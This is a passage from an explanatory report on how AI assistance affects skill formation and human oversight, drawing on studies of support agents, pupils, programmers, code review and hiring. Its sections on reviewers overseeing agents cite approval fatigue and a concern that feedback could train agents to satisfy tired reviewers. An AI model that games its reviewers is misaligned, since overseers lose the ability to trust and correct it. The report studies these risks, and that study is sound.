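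Agents kept their gains in speed when the assistant went down. Compared with before agents had the assistant, chats were about 10 to 15 percent shorter when it was working and about 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages. Outages were rare, and the chats that fell within them may have been easier, so the larger drop doesn't show that agents worked better without help. The change over time is more informative. Agents who had used the assistant for one month were hardly faster during an outage than they had been before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

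The gain also appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who mostly ignored them got no faster during outages, even after months of access. Both groups had spent extra months on the job, so ordinary experience is unlikely to explain the gain. But agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, and those who followed it most closely may also have been the fastest learners.

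This is the best workplace evidence of upskilling among the cases here, because it measures unaided performance in a real job and compares it with a record from before the AI was introduced. But the only measure for individual chats was their length, and a short chat can end with a wrong answer. The outages were also too brief to show how long the skill would last without the assistant.

The outages also did not test whether agents could spot a bad suggestion, which they might not learn to do even as they learned to answer customers. The study's evidence on this skill is less encouraging. Agents with more than a year's experience at first followed 30 percent of suggestions, compared with 37 percent among the newest agents, but the difference disappeared within five months. The best agents also came to follow more suggestions, even though the quality of their work had declined. Brynjolfsson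 and colleagues suspect that these agents were accepting adequate suggestions instead of taking the time to write better replies. As with the Polish endoscopists, the decline could reflect reduced effort rather than lost skill.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found that AI help can also leave people less able to work alone. They randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high-school pupils to practise mathematics without AI, with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, or with a guided GPT-4 tutor. The chatbot answered whatever pupils asked, including the problem itself. The tutor gave hints and prompted pupils to do their own working, but withheld the solution. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI.

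| Practice method | Practice score compared with ordinary practice | Exam score compared with ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both tools were a great success. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor avoided the harm, but Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that its users did not do significantly better in the exam than pupils who had never used AI. The experiment is good evidence that design can prevent a loss of learning, but not that AI tutoring beats ordinary practice. It also covered only one subject and did not follow pupils through years of use.

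### What makes a tool teach

The difference within the school experiment must come from the tool's design, because the pupils and the underlying model were the same. It is harder to explain why the support agents learned and the chatbot's users did not, because the two studies differ in many ways.

The support agents who followed suggestions most closely were the ones who improved, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that people learn less when they copy. Tsipursky suggests that the feedback mattered. An agent who sends a suggested reply sees at once how the customer reacts and then has to handle the next message, whereas a pupil who copies a solution may get no response that depends on having understood it. No experiment has yet compared these mechanisms directly.

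The tasks differ too. Reading and using a well-phrased question to a customer is a form of practice for the agent, whereas the answer to an equation shows a pupil little about how to solve it. The agents also still did much of the work themselves. They followed only 38 percent of the suggestions on average, and the assistant made none when it had too little training data for the situation. The pupils could have the chatbot do the whole exercise.

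The results probably also depended on what the AI replaced. The pupils in the comparison group had normal mathematics practice, which is designed to teach. An AI assistant can easily improve on the agents' brief weekly coaching, in which a busy manager might tell them to work faster without explaining how.

The evidence suggests that a tool meant to build skill should give hints before answers and let people try first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another study in which pupils learned more from AI answers after attempting the problems themselves. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) summarises five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro that suggest a reason. In one, people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI, but only 1 percent of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. The advice was deliberately wrong in almost every case, so the experiments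 do not show how people treat a mostly reliable assistant. But they suggest that seeing advice first can stop people from noticing that they don't know the answer.

A support company might not want to withhold answers while a customer waits. It could instead give trainees hints in practice chats and full suggestions in live ones, and occasionally test them with the assistant off. The outages were, in effect, an unplanned test of this kind.

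### How the best agents' methods spread

The AI company captured workers' skill at conversation, roughly as Taylor's planning office had done with cutting metal, without anyone having to work out the rules first. Training on examples can pick up knowledge that workers could not have written down. But nobody can read a language model and dispute it, as an engineer could with one of Taylor's formulas.

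The methods seem to have reached other agents. The researchers scored how similar the chats of high- and low-skilled agents were, with 1 meaning identical content. The score stayed at about 0.55 among agents without the assistant and rose to 0.61 among those with it, mostly because the less skilled agents changed how they wrote. Changes in what customers asked about could also have affected the scores. The assistant also saved the most time on problems an agent had rarely met, where colleagues' experience should help most.

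The best agents supplied much of this knowledge and gained least from it. They also had less reason to keep adding to it, since they could accept suggestions based on their own past work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions of the assistant could become worse at solving new problems if top agents stop finding original solutions. They also ask whether companies should pay workers for the data they provide. They found no such decline during the study. Agents who started later, with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

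Catrinescu estimates that expertise of this kind costs about €433,000 over a professional's career, counting tuition, lost earnings while studying, courses and unpaid hours of learning, and that the worker bears 93 percent of this. The paper assumes that an employer pays €600 for a year's AI licence. Catrinescu does not treat the gap as proof of waste, because a cheap textbook also contains knowledge that was expensive to acquire, although the textbook's author was paid for writing it.

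### A supplier that learns from every client

*The Capability Transfer*, a working paper revised in October 2026, models what happens when many firms rent AI from the same kind of vendor. It extends an earlier model of a single worker (covered in a later section) to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors do codified tasks, where the AI is good enough that skill matters little, while seniors do tacit tasks, which still need their judgement. The boundary between the two kinds of task moves as the AI improves.

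Catrinescu assumes that 60 percent of the firm's tasks are similar to those of other firms, so the vendor can learn them from its other clients. The other 40 percent depend on the firm's own customers, systems and history. Each year, the vendor's model gains 10 percent of the shared tasks it does not yet cover, and 3 percent of those it covers go out of date. The gains and losses balance when it covers 0.10/(0.10 + 0.03), or about 77 percent, of the shared tasks. One firm's staff are too few to affect this coverage, so a firm that lets its senior staff go still gets the same improvements to the tool.

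The firm's juniors meanwhile lose the practice they need to become senior. In the model, they get that practice only by working unaided on tasks the AI does not cover. By 2035 the firm has 96 percent as many juniors as in 2022, they do 43 percent of their work unaided, and there is 87 percent as much work that the AI does not cover. Multiplied together, these figures mean the firm produces new seniors at about 36 percent of the 2022 rate. Catrinescu also models a firm that gives juniors a fifth of the uncovered work to do without AI.

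| | 2022 | 2035, main case | 2035, juniors given uncovered work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of forming new seniors | 100% | 36% | 59% |
| Average junior skill (senior = 1) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Years of unaided practice to bring an average junior to senior level | 4.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Share of output lost for lack of seniors | 0% | 1.5% | 4.1% |

In the main case, the firm's wage bill is 21 percent lower in 2035 and it has lost little output, so a manager judged on the next three years has no obvious reason to object. By 2050 the firm has lost 9.1 percent of its output, compared with 4.7 percent for the firm that kept training its juniors on harder work. Some employers may choose to keep training juniors. Catrinescu notes that IBM announced plans to triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to secure its future senior staff.

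These results depend heavily on guesses. Catrinescu acknowledges that no published data measure how fast vendors codify tasks, and that nobody seems to have measured what share of tacit work is specific to one firm. In the model, juniors become seniors only through unaided practice, an assumption that is hard to reconcile with the support agents who learned by following an AI's suggestions. A defender could reply that the agents were learning routine work, and that workers can still learn harder judgement only by doing the task alone. Catrinescu leaves open whether a junior who works with AI and bears the consequences of its mistakes could learn that judgement too.

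Older machines also let less skilled people do skilled work, but Catrinescu argues that AI is different because those machines did not need their users' skill to stay useful. A lathe still works if nobody can turn metal by hand, but a model trained on tax questions goes out of date unless somebody keeps working out the new answers. A vendor could hire experts to do this, but the knowledge would then survive among people who work for the vendor.

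The main evidence that people can stop adding to a shared source of knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer each other's questions and which supplied training data for early models. According to figures Catrinescu cites, it received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models but sped up after ChatGPT appeared. Many programmers now ask an AI instead, so the decline doesn't show that they know less. But anyone can read or correct an answer on the forum, while a chatbot's answer is normally visible only to the user and the vendor.

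### Recording employees at work

In 2026, Meta tried to collect training data from its staff. Roytburg (2026) reported in April that the company was installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a future where AI agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it.

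Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Some worried about passwords and immigration documents, and others worried that the data would help to replace them. In June an engineer found that people across the company could see the recordings, including private conversations. Meta then paused the programme, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

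The programme resembles GE's record-playback, but Meta wanted something more ordinary than a machinist's skill. Meta said in its announcement that models were already good at coding and needed to learn things like choosing from dropdown menus. The case shows that a large company was willing to record its staff for this purpose, but not that it obtained their expertise.

Less intrusive methods than recording mouse movements may capture more of what experts know. For example, a firm that keeps the corrections its senior staff make to an AI's drafts has a record of their judgement. Catrinescu believes most firms still throw such corrections away, but that may be changing. The Irish Times column *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI collect the information.

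### More people who know the answer, but fewer independent checks

More people at the support company probably know how to solve a given problem than before, and an AI supplier also has a version of what the company's best agents knew. Oversight depends partly on where each person's knowledge came from. Suppose 20 of 100 agents know how to fix a rare payroll fault. After a year with the assistant, 60 know how, so the company copes better when the assistant is down. Then a change in a tax rule makes the fix wrong. The assistant keeps suggesting it, and the 40 agents who learned it from the assistant have little reason to object.

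Some of those 40 will notice when customers come back to complain, so the number of useful checkers is probably somewhere between 20 and 60. But the original 20 may not stay for long. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates of about 60 percent annual turnover in contact centres, and the new hires who replace them will learn from the assistant. The researchers studied a fairly stable product, and caution that where products change quickly, an assistant could hold back learning by spreading outdated practice.

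One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. A client that employs these reviewers keeps people who can find the supplier's mistakes. If the supplier employs them instead, the suggestions may improve just as much, but the client will have to rely on the supplier to judge their quality.

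## Software engineering: reviewing code that AI wrote

Software engineers matter more to this argument than most workers because they build AI systems as well as check them. They write the programs that train a model, test it and connect it to other software, often with another model's help. If they became worse at noticing faults in code, the faults they missed could end up in the AI that other occupations have to check. The evidence bears on all four links in the argument. A randomised trial tests the second, between practice and checking skill, and figures on entry-level jobs provide early evidence on the fourth, whether losses add up across society.

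### A trial with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to use Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program work on other tasks while it waits for data. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI that they had known about in advance.

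The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, employs Tamkin and supported the research. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in a hundred such trials. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

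The quiz tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind Trio, because Shen and Tamkin consider these skills important for overseeing code that AI writes. The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Screen recordings suggest this is because participants without AI had more practice with errors during the tasks. The median participant without AI ran into three, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them meant working out the ideas that the quiz later tested. Shen and Tamkin did not preregister the comparison between question types, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

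The trial shows weaker learning, not the decay of an established skill. The participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose, and an hour is too short for their other programming skills to fade. The paper's description of the gap as an "erosion" of skills is therefore misleading. The result could be an early stage of never-skilling, but only if the gap lasts. The programmers who had used AI might have caught up on their next project.

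Of the 52 participants, 29 reported at least seven years of coding experience and only four reported three years or less, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience. Experienced engineers, like trainees, can therefore miss the chance to learn a new tool when they use AI.

Unaided performance can be hard to test because some people use AI even when told not to. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to make sure that people were following the rules.

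### Six ways of using the assistant

The programmers with AI used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of them into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
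| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33 percent. This suggests that people can use an assistant and still learn. But the groups are small, and because participants chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may be people who would have learned well anyway.

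Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores. In customer support, by contrast, agents who followed the AI's suggestions most closely seemed to learn the most. One possible reason is that a support agent always has to deal with the customer's reply, whereas a programmer whose pasted code works the first time has nothing more to figure out.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025, looking for a pattern in their practice that could indicate reliance on AI. Among most users, those who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly. There was no such link among users who had been on teams for two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics.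 Among newer users who reached the collegiate contest, those who had shifted towards the pattern even tended to perform better when working without AI.

The paper's explanation is that contests that ban AI favor people who use it to supplement their practice over those who use it to replace practice. The data cannot prove this, since talented programmers may use AI differently for other reasons. But the finding is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's.

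### What Anthropic's engineers said

Anthropic (2025) studied everyday work among its own engineers and researchers. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53, and it also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent. The study is an early snapshot, taken when Claude Opus 4 was among the company's most capable models.

Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year before. Between February and August, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input in each transcript rose on average from about 10 to 21. The team that helps train new Claude models used Claude Code mostly to build new features, many of them for extra experiments, so it was already helping build its successors. Yet more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

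Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. Some interviewees explained that an engineer who hunts for a fault by hand learns how the system fits together by reading code unrelated to the fault, whereas Claude often goes straight to the fault. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", and said that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

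Other engineers rejected the worry. One said that exploring ideas quickly with AI had sped up their learning. Another admitted to losing skills but thought they could come back if necessary. The accountants in Finland took about two years to recover theirs. A third engineer argued that fear of "getting rusty" assumes coding will one day go back to how it was before AI. That argument is a good answer to the fear of having to write code by hand again, but not to the paradox of supervision, because a supervisor needs the skill while the AI is working.

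The study can't show how common either view is. About half of the respondents answered posts on Anthropic's internal channels, and the rest answered direct messages, which 69 percent of recipients ignored. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. The answers were not anonymous, and everyone worked for the company that sells Claude, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

More importantly, nobody tested the engineers' skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use generally have this weakness, because they show people applying the skills they have but not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI at work.

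AI can also weaken supervision by letting people take on work they are less able to judge. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers in which 45 percent described doing familiar work faster and 37 percent described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. At Anthropic, an engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface and told the impressed designers, "I just prompted it." The engineer had lost no skill and may have gained some, but was now responsible for code that a specialist could have judged better. Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to developers.

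### Who reviews the code

Programmers often submit a change as a pull request, which others can examine and discuss before it becomes part of the main program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16 percent.

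These figures look alarming, but many of the projects may rarely review anything. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared AI-written and human-written requests within the same projects. As shares of all requests, their counts come to:

| Recorded review | AI-written requests | Human-written requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 41% | 35% |
| By AI and people | 24% | 14% |
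| By people only | 6% | 17% |

In these projects, a person took part in about 30 percent of both AI-written and human-written requests, so people were no more likely to ignore AI-written code. But about 26 percent of their comments on AI-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a command to fix an error, compared with 2 percent on human-written ones. Most of the other comments counted as human review, a category broad enough to include a bare "thanks".

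None of this shows that more faults got through. Even when a request has no recorded review, the person who set the agent to work may have checked the code carefully before submitting it. Companies may also review code more strictly than open projects do. The authorship of the code is also uncertain. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 supposedly human-written requests that had come from bots or AI agents, and they may have missed others.

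The large share of reviews done by AI alone could help or harm oversight. An AI reviewer does not tire and can examine changes that nobody would otherwise have looked at. But if similar models write and review the code, they may miss the same faults, like the reviewers in the first section who all looked where one AI aid directed them. Duma and colleagues did not measure how many faults each kind of reviewer found.

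### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents harms the supervisor. A person who uses an agent must judge its plans and approve its actions while finishing their own work. The agent produces plans, commands and code faster than anyone can read them. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. They also take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As people spend less time looking for evidence and thinking through alternatives, they get worse at both and rely on the agent more.

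This argument combines fatigue, which goes away after a break, with lasting loss of skill. The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite on coding agents is mainly about fatigue, shortcuts and a growing distance from the code. For lasting loss of skill, they rely more on self-reports and on research into other kinds of work, including the Polish colonoscopy study. Their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore better supported as a description of what happens during a day of approving requests than of what happens over a career.

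They propose six groups of remedies, some for the developers of agents and others for the organisations that use them:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together, instead of asking for approval at every step. |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors in the agent's output and checks whether reviewers catch them. |
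| Training and exercises | Engineers regularly do their own work without AI. |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks. |
| Role design | Reviewers do not benefit from approving the work, and managers do not judge them by volume. |

Planted errors are probably the most useful of these for detecting a problem, because they directly measure how many errors people catch. But the employer has to remove every planted error that a reviewer misses, and reviewers may learn to look for the kinds of error the employer tends to plant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate staff. Studies of other tools support some of the remedies, but the paper does not test them on people who supervise agents.

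The paper also answers three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference between the two tools is real, but it does not rule out adaptation. Among the programmers whom Shen and Tamkin grouped by how they used AI, half learned about as much as those who worked without it.

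Mitchell and colleagues point out that a reader needs skill and attention to use an explanation, and may trust a wrong answer more because an explanation came with it. This is their response to the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They also dispute the argument that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI reliably do what people intend, because nobody has shown this to be possible and the feedback loop described in the first section could train agents to satisfy tired reviewers. That is a strong reason to keep checking today's agents, but we can't tell from it how much checking future agents will need.

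### Whether English is just another programming language

Some of Anthropic's engineers replied instead that programming has always moved to higher levels of abstraction. Early programmers wrote instructions close to the computer's own code and managed its memory by hand. Later languages handled these details automatically, and most programmers lost a deep understanding of them. If English is now becoming a programming language, losing the ability to write Python may matter as little as losing the ability to manage memory.

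Programmers could safely give up those older skills because a compiler, the program that translates a programming language into the computer's own code, follows a fixed specification of what each instruction means. Programmers can therefore usually work out what their program will do from the text they wrote, without reading the translation. If the compiler makes a mistake, an expert can demonstrate it by comparing the result with the specification, and one correction fixes the problem for everyone who uses the compiler.

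An agent has to interpret a request instead. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that deletes the records of inactive customers. In a programming language, the engineer would have to define "inactive", perhaps as no purchase in the past two years. If the engineer gives the agent no definition, the agent has to choose one. It might count from a customer's last login, and so delete the records of someone who buys every month by telephone. The program would run without an error message, and the same request might produce a different definition the next day. The engineer can't tell from the request which definition the agent used, so somebody has to read the code or test it on difficult cases.

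Managing people is a closer comparison, and some of Anthropic's engineers described themselves as managers of AI agents. Managers routinely approve work they have not read in full, relying on tests, specialists and the worker's record. But many managers of engineers used to write code themselves, as the programmers at Kongsberg had once run the machines. The next generation of managers may lack that experience.

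Good tests can supply part of the missing specification. If the engineer lists 50 customers and says which records the program should delete, it matters less how the agent wrote the code. The engineer then needs skill in choosing the test cases, such as thinking to include a customer who buys by telephone. Formal proofs, which a later section covers, go further by checking a program against a precise mathematical statement.

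The abstraction argument is therefore right about some skills. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less, and they left writing code out of their quiz. But an engineer who supervises an agent still has to recognise a fault and understand its cause. The programmers with AI fell furthest behind in finding errors.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Engineers have usually learned to find faults in their first jobs, so oversight could also suffer if companies hire fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed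 two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving their jobs, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers' summary of the research, adds that employment of young workers fell in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers rose in those that depend on tacit knowledge.

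Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that these findings are descriptive and do not estimate AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for differences in education between occupations, and it is smaller in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap persists when the researchers leave out computer occupations and technology firms, so a slump in the technology industry cannot be the whole explanation. The 19 percent figure covers young workers in many occupations, so it does not measure the change for programmers specifically.

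Evidence from France is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Fewer contracts also ended, so the number of young people at work may have fallen less than hiring did.

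The Canadian evidence for AI's role is weaker. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, January 2026) found, according to redim.ca, that employment had generally grown whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Employment in jobs that involve a lot of coding grew too, but mainly among people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, November). The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, but it measured the change from 2019, so some of that change may predate ChatGPT.

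Young people in all three countries seem to have more trouble getting hired, at least in some jobs exposed to AI. How much of this is due to AI is unclear. None of these studies measured skill, so they show at most that fewer people are getting the chance to learn.

### From fewer juniors to fewer reviewers

A fall in hiring would take years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose an occupation hires 1,000 juniors a year, half of them become expert reviewers after eight years, and each expert then works for another 20. The occupation has 500 × 20, or 10,000, expert reviewers. If hiring falls to 800 a year and stays there, the number of experts does not change for eight years. After that, 400 new experts arrive each year while 500 retire, so 18 years after the cut there are 9,000 left. If heavy use of AI also means that only 40 percent of the new recruits become experts, there are 8,200 left.

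The numbers are invented, but the delay would be similar in any occupation where expertise takes years to build. By the time employers noticed a shortage, they would need another eight years to train replacements. But the shortage might never occur. Hiring could recover, or juniors could learn faster with AI, so that fewer recruits might produce as many experts.

Juniors who do get jobs may learn less from their colleagues. Matt Beane, a management researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, says AI speeds up senior engineers but can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with experts. One Anthropic employee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions now went to Claude instead of colleagues. A senior engineer there was sad that juniors asked for help less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Shen and Tamkin's trial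 gives some reason to doubt that they learn faster, since people who get an answer quickly may not learn to find it themselves. But the trial did not compare AI with help from a colleague, who can also give the answer too soon.

Meanwhile, the amount of code to check may grow much faster than the number of experts falls. Anthropic reports that accepted pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67 percent when its engineers adopted Claude Code. After such a rise, an organisation with the same number of reviewers would have to spend two-thirds more time on review to check each change as thoroughly as before, or spend about 40 percent less time on each change. That would strain oversight more than losing a tenth of the reviewers over 18 years.

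## Models of skill loss across an organisation and a population

Employers and workers keep responding to AI as it improves, and their responses can slow a loss of skill or speed it up. The calculation that left an occupation with 8,200 expert reviewers omitted these responses, because it assumed that hiring and learning change once and then stay fixed. Several mathematical models published in 2026 include them, covering a single organisation, a population of workers, and the knowledge a society shares.

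These models assume that AI can remove practice and that unpractised skill fades, then calculate when the losses would add up, which is the fourth link in the argument. They don't test any of the four links. Nearly all their numbers are illustrative, so the percentages below describe invented organisations and populations.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for one kind of error with help from an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organisation's reserve is the checking skill its staff still have when the checker stops. Some of this skill fades in each period, and managers decide how much to spend on replacing it, either by training staff or by having them do some routine work without automation. The managers foresee the fading and bear the full cost of every missed error, so the result does not depend on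 their being careless or pushing harm onto others.

To put people and machines on one scale, Gan and Gan use the sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells faulty work from sound work. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error, so the index also counts false alarms:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1.35 for 91.1 percent, and −1.645 for 5 percent. Reviewers who catch half of all errors and wrongly reject 5 percent of sound work have a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. If they catch 91.1 percent of errors with the checker's help and still wrongly reject 5 percent of sound work, their d′ rises to about 2.99.

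The squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add. The reviewers alone have a squared d′ of 2.71 (1.645²), and the reviewers and checker together have about 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25. Untrained people would have a squared d′ of 0.25, so the reviewers' trained skill accounts for 2.46 of their 2.71.

On this scale, extra skill is worth less as the checker improves. One more unit of reviewer skill would raise the share of errors caught from 50 to about 61 percent without the checker, but only from 91.1 to about 93.5 percent with it. If the checker contributed 16 instead of 6.25, the same gain in skill would add about a tenth of a percentage point. The extra skill costs the same in each case, so managers with a better checker buy less of it.

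Gan and Gan calculate what happens in three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has had a long spell without a failure:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
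| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

When the best checker fails, the staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, not many more than the 12.6 percent that untrained people would catch. The danger is greatest at the start of the interruption. Managers begin to rebuild skill immediately, and after ten periods the best-equipped organisation is only about six percentage points behind the worst-equipped one.

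Buying the best checker is still the right choice for an organisation that wants to miss the fewest errors in the long run. In the simulation, where the checker is down a fifth of the time, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest. It does miss more errors when the checker is down (41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent). Hospitals that use AI in colonoscopy may face a similar trade-off.

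The average is a poor guide if errors become more common just when the checker fails. For example, a change to a computer system might disable the checker and introduce new faults at the same time. An organisation worried about this can set a floor, such as catching at least half of all errors whenever the checker is down. In the illustration, this floor adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the best one.

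The result depends on the assumption that people and the checker supply the same kind of evidence, so that more of one makes the other less useful. Some tools work differently. If a tool flags suspicious places that only an expert can interpret, improving the tool makes expertise more valuable, and managers would have a reason to keep more of it.

### How large the reserve has to be

Retraining staff after the checker fails cannot help with decisions due before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff need a skill of 1 to meet their target, lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. They must make the current decision and the next three with the skill they already have. If they start with exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, they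 must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

The rule can be combined with d′ to calculate how much skill an organisation needs. Catching 90 percent of errors with 5 percent false alarms requires a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. The square of this is 8.56, of which trained skill has to supply 8.31. An organisation with exactly that much skill would catch 90 percent of errors at the first decision but only about 81 percent at the fourth. To stay at 90 percent throughout, it would need 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4, which is more than four times the skill of the reviewers in the earlier example.

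A calculation of this kind could justify a specific minimum amount of practice in rules like those for pilots and reactor operators, which count landings and shifts. Gan and Gan would instead base the minimum on the errors that people must be able to catch. An employer would first have to measure how fast the skill fades and how long retraining takes. None of the evidence Gan and Gan review includes both figures for people who check AI's work.

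The organisation can keep a smaller reserve if some training is already under way, if it can quickly bring in experts, or if it has a second checker. It may need no reserve if it can safely postpone its decisions. The size of the reserve depends on how long failures last as well as how often they happen. A checker that fails often but for only one period at a time requires a smaller reserve than one that fails rarely but for four periods at a time, even if both are available for the same share of the year.

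Staff can also accept more false alarms during an interruption. In the organisation with the best checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases initial detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, but staff then wrongly reject four times as much sound work.

### When a population cannot easily go back

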